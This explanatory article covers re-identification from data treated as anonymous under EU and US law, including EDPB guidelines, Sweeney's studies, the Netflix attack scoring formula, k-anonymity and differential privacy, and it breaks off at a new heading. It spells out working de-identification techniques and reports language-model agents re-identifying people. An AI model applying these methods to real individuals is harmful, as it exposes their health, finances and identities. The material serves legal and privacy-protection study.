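# What AI models can infer about individuals from data the law treats as non-personal

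## Which data does the law treat as non-personal?

Data protection law governs information about identifiable people. In the European Union the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and gives organisations that hold personal data duties to the people concerned. Data that isn't about an identifiable person is non-personal, and those duties don't apply to it. Anonymised medical records, official statistics, company accounts and industrial machine logs mostly fall into this category. Someone who patiently combines them with other information can still learn facts about individuals. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can now search and reason over it, are reducing the labour this takes and therefore its cost, which is one factor in the legal test of whether a person is identifiable.

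The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it put out for consultation in July 2026. A research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses alongside each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. It has deleted the original records. A friend who knows those three facts about a patient, and also knows that the patient is in the table, could infer the diagnosis. So the institute considers who might plausibly get hold of the table: its own staff, a hacker, a court, or someone who receives it by mistake. None of them would know which patients are in it, and the patients' friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to see it. On that reasoning, the table can be anonymous in law, even though someone with the friend's knowledge could still infer a diagnosis from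 it.

### The definition and its two questions

Article 4(1) of the GDPR, as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidance on the Regulation on a framework for the free flow* (2019), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being as opposed to a company, and the plain-language version in the Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* uses "living individual" instead. A person can be identified directly or indirectly, through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or facts specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity.

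The EDPB treats information as anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record or a photograph relates to the person in it through its content. Facts about things can relate to a person through the purpose they are used for. The value of a house becomes information about the owner when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes, and a car's service record becomes information about the mechanic when someone uses it to judge how productive the mechanic is. Information can also relate to a person through its effect, even if it was collected for another purpose. A taxi firm may collect the positions of its cars only to plan better routes, but the positions also show when each driver takes a break, so the firm could come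 to treat one driver differently from another. The EDPB asks for a concrete possibility of such treatment. The contents of a file therefore do not alone determine its legal status, because a new use can make the same file relate to a person.

The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing that person from others in a given context, so that one could treat them differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, perhaps only one person does both, which is enough to identify them. *Personal Data*, from the French regulator CNIL, makes the same point with statements that name no one: the owner of a car with a certain number plate subscribes to a certain magazine, or the son of the doctor at a given street address does badly at school.

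Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the front of the GDPR, a test of whether someone is identifiable must cover every means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify that person, whether the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or somebody else would use it. One such means is singling the person out. The quotation is from the British text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 26 UK GDPR*. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors: the money and time required, the technology available when the data is processed, and technological developments.

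Data counts as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone from it is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. That chance can differ between holders of the same file, as the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB*. It can also rise over time even if the file doesn't change, and if it stops being insignificant, the data becomes personal data again. The EDPB expects AI agents (language models that search, read and reason over many steps with little human direction) to further cut the time and cost of identifying people.

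### What falls outside the definition

The European Commission divides non-personal data by origin into data that never concerned an identifiable person and personal data that was later anonymised.

Pseudonymised data is easily confused with anonymised data, but it is still personal. In a drug trial, researchers might replace each participant's name with a code and keep the list of codes and names in a password-protected database. The trial file is then only pseudonymised, because anyone who can use the list can restore the names. Data is anonymous only when nobody relevant can link it to an individual by means reasonably likely to be used. An anonymous file may still be record-level data, with a separate entry for each individual, provided that none of them can be identified in this way. If an anonymisation technique protects nearly all the patients in a hospital file but leaves a few identifiable,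 the EDPB would treat the whole file as subject to the GDPR, unless the holder handles those patients' entries separately.

Aggregate data consists of totals, averages and counts about groups. The European Commission, borrowing an example from the EDPB's predecessor, cites a transport operator's finding that a route carries 160 percent more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays. This finding counts as anonymous because nobody can pick out any one passenger's journey from it. But the EDPB accepts that totals may relate to individuals if a technique exists that could extract facts about them from those totals.

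Under Recital 14, the GDPR does not cover information about companies, including their names, legal forms and contact details, except when it identifies a person, for example when a company is named after its owner.

Machine data can also be non-personal. The European Commission's examples include weather readings from sensors on wind turbines, maintenance needs of industrial machines, high-frequency trading data, and farm data on the use of water and pesticides. However, the Commission treats a quality control report from a production line as personal data if a reader can trace the results to the workers who set the production parameters, even though every number in the report describes a product.

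### How EU law handles non-personal and mixed files

Two EU regulations deal directly with non-personal data, and both define it as data other than personal data. Regulation 2018/1807, which has applied since 28 May 2019, mainly binds governments. Under it, a member state may not require anyone to keep non-personal data on its territory unless the requirement is justified by public security and proportionate to that aim.

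Most real datasets mix personal and non-personal data. A company's tax record, for example, may include the name and telephone number of its managing director. Regulation 2018/1807 then applies to the non-personal part and the GDPR to the personal part. If the parts are "inextricably linked", the GDPR's rights and obligations apply to the entire dataset, however small the personal part is.

Neither regulation defines that phrase. European Commission guidance, which does not bind the courts, takes it to cover cases where separating personal from non-personal data is impossible, or where the controller considers it technically unfeasible or economically inefficient. The guidance gives the example of sales reports built on customer records, where a firm would have to pay for two software systems to keep the personal and non-personal data apart. Businesses are not required to separate mixed datasets,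 so the GDPR will generally govern them unless a firm separates out the non-personal part.

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives users of connected products, such as cars, farm machinery and home appliances, access to the data those products generate, whether personal or not. Its rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Where the Act conflicts with data protection law, data protection law prevails. When personal and non-personal data are inextricably linked, the GDPR covers both.

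The Data Act is unusual in that it restricts the use of non-personal data too. A data holder, typically the manufacturer, may use such data only under a contract with the user. It may not use the data to work out the user's economic situation, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position. It may pass non-personal product data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user. A third party that receives data at the user's request may not use it for profiling unless this is necessary to provide the requested service. The lawmakers evidently thought that machine data could reveal a good deal about whoever runs the machine, though the limits on data holders mostly protect commercial interests, not privacy.

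A pending bill, the Digital Omnibus, would merge Regulation 2018/1807 into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's original draft would also have changed the definition of personal data, but the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

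### The American counterparts

US law has no single equivalent of Article 4(1). Health records come under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities". A covered entity can de-identify records in either of two ways (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*).

One is a checklist known as safe harbour. The entity removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, email addresses, biometric identifiers and full-face photographs. It may keep only the year of a date and the first three digits of a ZIP code, and it must replace those digits with zeros if 20,000 people or fewer live in the area they cover. All ages above 89 go into one group of 90 or older. The entity must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with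 the only local case of a rare disease, which fails this condition even if it has removed every identifier on the list.

The alternative is expert determination, in which a person with recognised statistical expertise documents that the risk of re-identification is very small. Re-identification means working out which person a supposedly anonymous record or text belongs to. Expert determination costs more but preserves more of the data's analytical value.

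California's Consumer Privacy Act, which covers consumer data generally, excludes "deidentified" information and "aggregate consumer information" from personal information. Information is deidentified if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to stop anyone associating the data with a consumer or household, commit publicly not to attempt re-identification, and bind every recipient by contract to the same terms. Aggregate consumer information describes a group or category of consumers and cannot reasonably be linked to any one consumer or household.

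The same file can therefore have a different status in each system. Its status under safe harbour depends mainly on which fields remain, while its status under the GDPR depends on whether people could use those fields to identify someone. A hospital file that passes the safe harbour checklist might well contain enough detail for someone in Europe to single out a patient.

### Which duties fall away

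According to Rijo, a holder of anonymous data needs no lawful basis to process it, faces no limit on how long to keep it, and does not have to meet requests for access or deletion. The GDPR's stricter rules for special categories of data, such as health data, do not apply either. The holder can sell the file, publish it, or give it to a language model to analyse.

Anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing, so the controller needs a legal basis for it and must tell people about it. In the EDPB's view, the controller should also document the method and the tests of whether it worked. The EDPB warns controllers against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while the individuals are still identifiable.

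### What an analyst can do with the data

An analyst has four basic operations for learning about individuals from this kind of data. The examples are again from the EDPB.

Linkage is matching a record in one dataset to a record about the same person in another. If a second dataset contains names as well as the sex, year of birth and postcode recorded in the table of diagnoses, a successful match attaches a name to a diagnosis.

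Attribute inference is deducing a fact about a person that the data does not state. Suppose an app's location file, with names removed, shows one user in a residential building from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. and in an office building from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. every weekday. An analyst can infer which building is the user's home and which is their workplace, though the file labels neither. Attribute inference is also possible from totals. If a line manager sees only the overall scores from a staff survey, and they show that everyone took part and no answer was higher than 3 out of 5, the manager knows that each team member has a critical view of the company culture.

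Membership inference means deducing that a person's data was in the dataset used to produce a statistic or model. For example, an analyst who deduces that Alex's data was in a dataset of rowing club members learns that Alex belongs to the club. The same deduction about a register of patients with a particular illness would reveal that Alex has that illness.

Reconstruction recovers individual records from published aggregate data. For example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. According to an internal report, there are six engineers, and the five on the product team earn €480,000 of that. Subtracting gives the sixth engineer's salary, €70,000. Real attacks use the same principle to solve for many unknowns at once.

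An analyst can combine these operations, for example by inferring a home address from the location file and then using that address to link the file to a named list.

Two numbers describe how well any such attempt goes. Precision is the share of the identifications made that are right. Recall is the share of all targets correctly identified:

precision = correct identifications ÷ identifications made

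recall = correct identifications ÷ all targets

Suppose a file holds 1,000 anonymous patients' records. An analyst names 100 of the patients and gets 90 right, for a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 9 percent. If the analyst named all 1,000 and got 300 right, precision and recall would both be 30 percent. An analyst who may decline to answer when unsure can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, so either figure means little without the other.

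For the EDPB, a technique can succeed even if it works against only one individual in a large dataset, so low recall is no defence in law. Low precision, however, can make a technique ineffective. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation, but the inference succeeds for only one of them, and there is no way except guessing to tell which. The EDPB does not count that technique as effective, because nobody could act on the result.

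## How can a record without a name identify someone?

In the EDPB's table of diagnoses, a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode each reveal only a little about who the patient is, but together they may fit only one person, which makes linkage possible. How often that happens can be worked out partly by counting how many people share each combination.

### Counting the combinations

Take the full date of birth and the full ZIP code, the American postcode. About 330 million people live in the United States. They divide into 2 sexes, some 29,000 birth dates (80 years' worth) and some 33,000 ZIP codes:

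2 × 29,000 × 33,000 ≈ 1.9 billion combinations

That is an average of 0.17 people per combination. If each person were equally likely to have any combination, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be about e^(−0.17), or 84 percent.

The real share is lower because people are unevenly distributed. Suppose one ZIP code has 5,800 residents and another has 58,000, and there are 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date. About 90 percent of residents in the small ZIP code have a combination that no one else there shares, but only 37 percent in the large one do. Since ten times as many people live in the large one, the overall figure is 42 percent. If the same people were spread evenly over both ZIP codes, 58 percent would be unique. Ages are also unevenly distributed, most visibly in university towns.

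The best-known estimate is in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used 1990 census data to find that sex, date of birth and ZIP code were likely to single out 87 percent of Americans. The figure was 53 percent with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18 percent with the county.

Her method was rough. She split the residents of each ZIP code into eight age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, which for ages 19 to 24 is 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380. She counted everyone in a band as likely unique if there were no more people than combinations, and no one if there were more. One ZIP code in New York State that includes a university had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so she counted none of them. If there had been 300 fewer, she would have counted them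 all. If birthdays fall at random, a little over a third would be unique in either case.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, replaced the all-or-nothing rule with an expected value. If n people share a sex, an age and a ZIP code, and births spread evenly over the year, then the number with a birthday to themselves is on average

n × (364/365)^(n−1)

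The national total was 63.3 percent for the 2000 census and 61 percent for 1990. Golle had too little information about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that coarse ZIP code data in the 1990 census contributed to it. Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed too, because it treats everyone in a band below the threshold as unique.

Golle also showed how much depends on the exact date of birth. Sex, ZIP code and year of birth single out only 0.2 percent of Americans. People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. Sex, county and full date of birth single out 14.8 percent of the population and leave 43.6 percent in a group of five or fewer.

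Putting a name to a unique record requires a named list to match it against. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She used this kind of linkage to find the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of the state, in hospital data that carried no names.

*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes how Sweeney later tried the method on more people. Of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a DNA research project, 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97 percent of those names, allowing for nicknames, so the team had correctly identified about 40 percent of the 579.

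### k-anonymity

Fields that identify people in combination, such as sex, birth date and ZIP code, are called quasi-identifiers. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs in at least k records. A publisher can achieve this by making values coarser or deleting records with rare combinations.

These six records come from an example of Sweeney's, with the dates of birth cut to years. They are 2-anonymous.

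| Race | Year of birth | Sex | ZIP code | Medical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | male | 02141 | short of breath |
| Black | 1965 | male | 02141 | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | female | 02138 | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | female | 02138 | hypertension |
| White | 1967 | male | 02138 | chest pain |
| White | 1967 | male | 02138 | chest pain |

Suppose you know that a neighbour is in the table. If he is the black man born in 1965, you can't tell whether he has chest pain or shortness of breath, because the matching records differ. But if your neighbour is the black woman born in 1965, both matching records list hypertension, so you learn her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. A larger k would not fix this, because a hundred matching records with the same diagnosis would reveal it just as surely.

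Another weakness is that the publisher has to decide in advance which fields an outsider might know. This is feasible for a hospital table with a few demographic columns, but nearly impossible for a list of everything a person has bought or watched, because an acquaintance might know any of the entries.

### The Netflix attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a $1 million prize for improving its film recommendations. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could find a subscriber's record while knowing far fewer of that person's ratings.

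The attacker begins with a few films that the target has seen, plus rough ratings and dates. A chat with a colleague might supply these. A program then scores every record in the file against them:

score = sum over known films of w × [ e^(−rating gap/1.5) + e^(−date gap/30) ]

w = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

The gaps are absolute differences, in stars and in days. (The paper prints the exponents without minus signs, which is evidently a mistake because closer matches have to score higher.) The weight w makes rarely rated films count for more. A film that 100 subscribers rated has 2.5 times the weight of one that 100,000 rated, because a rating of it matches far fewer people.

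The exponentials make the method tolerant of errors. A rating that is one star off still gets 51 percent of the credit for an exact match, and a date that is two weeks off gets 63 percent. If the attacker is wrong about a film, the true record loses some points but can still be the best match. For the same reason, small random changes by the publisher give little protection.

Next the program compares the best score with the second best. It reports a match only if the gap exceeds 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Netflix had released the records of about one in eight subscribers, so the target might well be missing from the file, in which case the highest-scoring record would belong to somebody else. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it reported no match with high probability. The rule also matters legally, because the EDPB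 discounts a technique if nobody can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the method singled out 99 percent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68 percent. Without any dates, it could still single out 84 percent of subscribers if the attacker was right about six of eight films outside the 500 most popular. The method worked so well because tastes vary widely. Most subscribers, compared with anyone else in the file, had in common fewer than half of the films that either person had rated.

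These percentages come from simulations in which the clues were drawn from the Netflix records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also ran a much smaller test on real people. They looked for Netflix records matching a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, and found matches for two. The best record was ahead of the next by 28 standard deviations for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the matched records contained strong opinions about political and religious films that the person had not shared on IMDb.

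The attack took expertise to design in 2008. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents repeat it from plain instructions.

### Search histories and phone locations

Also in 2006, the internet company AOL released search histories without the users' names. Searches often mention places, employers, illnesses and hobbies. Few people live in a given town, work in a given trade and also follow a given niche interest, so a long history can point to one person even if they never searched for their own name. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories rich in such details, and an agent with web access produced names for 10 of them that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. Whoever makes such a match also learns what that person asked about their health, debts or family crises.

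Location data is at least as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each point in a person's trace gave the hour and their location, as precisely as the network's antennas allowed. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people.

Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness only slightly. Uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would lower uniqueness by only about a fifth.

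One objection was that 1.5 million people is a small population. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four location points would still single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure is an extrapolation. They could prove only that four points would single out at least 22 percent, though with five points that lower bound rose to 87 percent. Researchers have found people similarly easy to single out in card payment records.

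### The chance that a match is right

Many published files cover only a sample of the population, so the publisher can dispute an apparent match. Suppose a health insurer releases 1,000 records from its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's sex, birth date and ZIP code, and that record describes failed cancer treatment. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to another Californian with the same details.

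Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, who devised this example, worked out how likely the insurer's reply is to be true. Let n be the size of the population and p the probability that a randomly chosen member has the employee's combination of attributes. Then

chance that the employee is unique = (1 − p)^(n−1)

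chance that the match is correct = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (np)

The second figure is higher, because an attacker who has to choose between two lookalikes will still be right half the time.

The frequency of a combination of attributes, p, is hard to estimate because most combinations never appear in a small sample. Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which estimates the frequency of missing combinations from how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. Its estimate of the share of unique people was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points when it was fitted to the full population, and by 4.1 points when it was fitted to a 1 percent sample. About 7 percent of the people it rated more than 95 percent likely to be unique were not.

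The model estimated a 58 percent chance that William Weld's combination of sex, birth date and ZIP code was unique, and therefore a 77 percent chance that Sweeney had the right record. If the hospital data had also listed that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 percent. The paper's best-known claim is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans, but the calculation covered only Massachusetts.

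### How identification scales

Picking the right person out of 100 candidates is easier than picking them out of a million, and most techniques have only had small tests. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, proposed a formula for forecasting the share of people a technique will correctly identify among n candidates:

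κ(n) = (1/(nd)) × [ (Γ(1+α)/Γ(d+α)) × (Γ(n+d+α)/Γ(n+α)) − α ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The parameters d and α come from a model of how a population splits into groups of people who look identical to the attacker. A researcher can fit them to the results of a small test. Once n is much larger than α, κ falls roughly in proportion to n^(d−1). Increasing the number of candidates tenfold would then cut the success rate by about a fifth if d is 0.9, but by more than four-fifths if d is 0.2.

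In one worked example, a technique identifies 99 percent of people among 100 candidates and 80 percent among 1,000. The forecast for 10,000 candidates is about 21 percent. Extending a straight line through the first two results, with the number of candidates on a logarithmic scale, would give 61 percent.

Rocher and colleagues tested the formula on 476 measured curves by fitting it to the early part of each curve and predicting the end. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of those predictions, in percentage points.

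| Type of matching | What the attacker compares | Error when fitted to the first 1% | Error when fitted to the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | fixed fields, such as birth date and ZIP code | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| Sparse | a few items from a long list, such as installed apps | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Robust | noisy evidence, such as faces or writing | 18.3 | 10.2 |

An exponential curve, which earlier researchers had used for such forecasts, was off by 12 to 18 points even when given the first 10 percent. The theory behind the new formula strictly covers only exact matching, so the evidence that it works for the other types is empirical.

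The paper's boldest forecasts go well beyond these tests. It predicts that a face recognition system tested on 1 million faces would correctly identify 62 percent of people from a single photograph among all 7.53 billion humans. This is a 7,500-fold extrapolation, while the formula behind it was checked mostly on ten-fold and hundred-fold extrapolations. The paper also predicts that identifying authors by their writing works in small groups but quickly becomes less accurate beyond 100 to 1,000 people. That forecast holds only for the technique that produced the data, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) has since used language models to adapt the Netflix attack to raw text.

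An average success rate can also hide the people most at risk. Rocher and colleagues point out that a technique that succeeds 5 percent of the time still identifies somebody. The people it identifies may be the same unusual ones every time.

### Unique is not the same as identified

Some statisticians and companies have long argued that studies like these overstate the danger. Suppose three other people in the population share the target's details. A 1 percent sample that includes one of the four has a 97 percent chance of leaving out the other three. The record will then look unique in the file, but an attacker who doesn't know whether the target was sampled has only a one in four chance of being right that the record is the target's.

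The attacker also needs a source that names the target and records the same facts in the same way. Cambridge's voter list left out everyone who wasn't registered, so a record's only match on the list could have been the wrong resident. A person may be unique on 15 attributes without appearing on any list that includes names and all 15.

The main field evidence for this view is *A systematic review of re-identification attacks on health data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which found 14 published attacks. Only two were on data that the publisher had de-identified to an existing standard. Only one of those two involved health data, and it succeeded for 0.013 percent of records, or about 1 in 7,700. A later review of 60 cases, in *de identification guideline* (2020), concluded that better methods might have prevented most of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need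 for De-identification Best Practices* also did not treat Sweeney's genome result as evidence against de-identification. The volunteers in that study had given full birth dates and ZIP codes, which the American safe harbour checklist would have removed.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. El Emam and colleagues called it insufficient for judging whether de-identification works, because most of the attacks were small and the overall success rate was high. They also had a commercial interest. In a later notice, *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that they had done consulting work on de-identification. People who re-identify patients for blackmail or profit have no reason to publish, and according to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, the attacks on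 record came mainly from researchers who wanted to prove a point.

Researchers and journalists have also re-identified people in large datasets since that review. Rocher and colleagues cite two cases from 2016. Australia's health department published medical records for 10 percent of the population, and researchers re-identified people in them six weeks later. Journalists identified German politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million citizens and uncovered details of their health and sexual preferences.

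The 2019 model is a fairly good response to the argument from sampling. An attacker can use it to calculate the chance of a correct match for each person and act only where that chance is high, so a publisher can't assume that a small sample protects everyone in it. However, the attacker still needs a source that includes names, and the objection still holds where no such source exists.

*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* offers a more direct test, because it used data from an environmental health study redacted to the safe harbour level. The attackers did not know the participants' names or addresses, but they correctly named 8 of 32 participants from one community, or 25 percent. Earlier tests on data redacted to that level had identified 0.013 and 0.04 percent of people, using only demographic fields. Thirty-two people are too few to give a general rate, but the result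 suggests that the checklist can make records harder to link by age and address while leaving in other details that identify the person.

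## When does a correct guess about a person count as a disclosure from the data?

A correct guess about someone can come from a general pattern or from that person's own record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed a large group of volunteers until 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who meets a chain smoker in their thirties today can infer that the smoker has a raised risk of lung cancer, and an insurer might charge them more because of it. But the smoker wasn't born when the study ended, so the inference can't have come from their data. If a reader of the study had instead worked out that a particular volunteer had a tumour, that information would have come from the volunteer's own record. Kifer and colleagues,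 most of them at the US Census Bureau, count only the second case as a privacy breach, even if the first is unwelcome.

The EDPB makes the same distinction in its draft guidelines. Someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. The conclusion about Connor is personal data because it concerns an identified person, but the statement about green is still anonymous. Similarly, a bank's anonymised loan records may show that borrowers with certain attributes tend to default. If the bank uses this pattern to rate a new applicant as high risk, the loan records can still be anonymous, since the applicant was never in them.

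A borrower who is in the loan records is a harder case. Suppose 400 past borrowers share her attributes and 120 of them, including her, defaulted. Anyone who knows her attributes could use the records to estimate her risk of default at 30 percent. Without her record, the estimate would be 119 out of 399, or 29.8 percent, so her own data makes almost no difference. But if nobody else in the records has her attributes, searching for them returns her actual repayment history, and would return nothing if her record were removed.

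### Taking the person out of the data

This comparison works for any kind of release, such as a table, a statistic or a trained model. Let D be the original dataset, D′ a copy without the person's data, and A the process that produces the release from a dataset. The test is to run A on both datasets and try the same inference on each output. An inference that works equally well on A(D′) can't depend on the person's data, because D′ contains none, while one that works only on A(D) came from that data.

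Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016), in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, proposed a version of this test in response to 2014 guidance from EU regulators. The guidance listed as a risk the possibility of deducing one attribute from others "with significant probability". The paper argues that this criterion, taken literally, would rule out every useful dataset, because people analyse data to find such relationships. In the proposed test, a machine learning program uses the anonymised file to predict a person's sensitive attribute, such as a salary or diagnosis. The program then repeats the prediction using a file made without that person's data. If it assigns similar probabilities both times, the prediction came from the rest of the group. Passing is limited evidence that the file is safe, since a different program might extract more about the person.

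Comparing what can be inferred with and without one person's record can mislead when groups are small. In Sweeney's six-record table, both black women born in 1965 had hypertension. If one woman's record is removed, a neighbour could still infer her diagnosis from the other's, which suggests that her own data played no part. But a pattern among two patients is hardly general knowledge. Acs and colleagues accept inferences from a group only if it is large enough, and they admit that there is no objective cut-off. Facts about a building's residents, for example, may be acceptable only if the building is large enough.

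### The No Inference criterion

No Inference is one of three criteria in the EDPB draft for testing whether data is anonymous. Data meets this criterion if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it.

An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must rely on the data being tested, and use of the inferred information must be liable to affect the person's rights and interests. It must also not be obtainable from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. The EDPB uses "population at large" to mean a large group whose characteristics are extrapolated from a sample, with no remaining connection to the individuals in it, so two patients in a table would not qualify.

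"Connor likes green" is therefore specific but not meaningful. The same is true of the bank's prediction about the new applicant, even though the bank could refuse the loan because of it.

Ideally, whoever tests the data traces how the inference works. Where the reasoning is too opaque for that, as it often is with machine learning, the draft allows the comparison between D and D′. Footnote 43 illustrates this with a fictional John Smith. Even without his records, an analyst may be able to infer something about him from people who resemble him, such as residents of the same city, and the draft does not count that inference as drawn from his data. If the original dataset no longer exists, the tester can instead show that the inference was possible from general knowledge.

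Lucky guesses, such as the salary estimates described earlier, don't violate the criterion either. The criterion also applies to AI models. If a user prompts a model with known facts about someone to elicit new ones, a specific and meaningful answer would violate the criterion.

### From the comparison to differential privacy

It is hard to judge how much an exact figure reveals about one person, because that depends on what the reader already knows. Kifer and colleagues imagine a 52-year-old woman called Jessie and an office that publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data, 523. If the office had replaced her record with that of a 60-year-old man, the figure would have been 522. Someone who knows everyone else's record can therefore work out from the published figure that Jessie is a 52-year-old woman, while most other people would learn next to nothing about her.

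Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, gets around the problem by making the output random. The office adds a random number to the count, so that either dataset could have produced any given figure, and limits how much the probabilities can differ. A process A is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every possible output O,

P[A(D) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) = O]

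The limit applies in both directions because the two datasets are interchangeable. D′ may omit the person or record a different value for them. A smaller ε means stronger protection, but at ε = 0 the output could not depend on anyone's data, so it would be useless.

For Jessie's count, the office can achieve ε = 1 by adding random whole-number noise that becomes e (about 2.72) times less likely with each step away from zero. A published count of 525 requires noise of 2 if the true count is 523 and 3 if it is 522, so it is about 2.72 times as likely when the true count is 523. A published count of 520 requires noise of −3 or −2, respectively, so it is about 2.72 times as likely when the true count is 522.

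Now take an attacker who knows every other record, and who initially sees a 10 percent chance that Jessie is a 52-year-old woman. Under Bayes' rule, as *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* sets out, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε:

new odds ≤ (0.10 / 0.90) × 2.72 ≈ 0.302

new probability ≤ 0.302 / 1.302 ≈ 23 percent

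The exact count would have made the attacker certain. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that at ε = 5, a suspicion of 10 percent can rise to 94 percent. Repeated releases also weaken the protection. Two outputs at ε = 1 count as one at ε = 2, which can raise the same 10 percent suspicion to 45 percent.

The inequality has to hold for every possible pair of datasets, so it also covers the case of the two women with hypertension. Any exact table would fail, because there is always some record whose removal would change it.

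The 23 percent cap applies only if everyone else's data stays the same. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) shows that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to a causal one, in which one person's data point changes and the others do not, even if they are correlated with it. So differential privacy does not limit what an outsider can learn about you from other people's data.

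Ted describes a survey method that shows both effects. Researchers want to know how many people use illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" 75 percent of the time and a non-user 25 percent. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which makes ε about 1.1, and a "yes" can raise a 10 percent suspicion that the respondent uses drugs to only 25 percent.

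Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people say "yes". About 500 of the 1,000 answers were random, and about 250 of those were "yes". The other 150 "yes" answers came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of that group use drugs. Someone who had assumed that 10 percent of such people use drugs will now estimate a 30 percent chance for any similar person, whether or not that person took part. A respondent's own answer could not have changed the estimate this much, and differential privacy permits this change by design.

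### Attacks that only fill in the blanks

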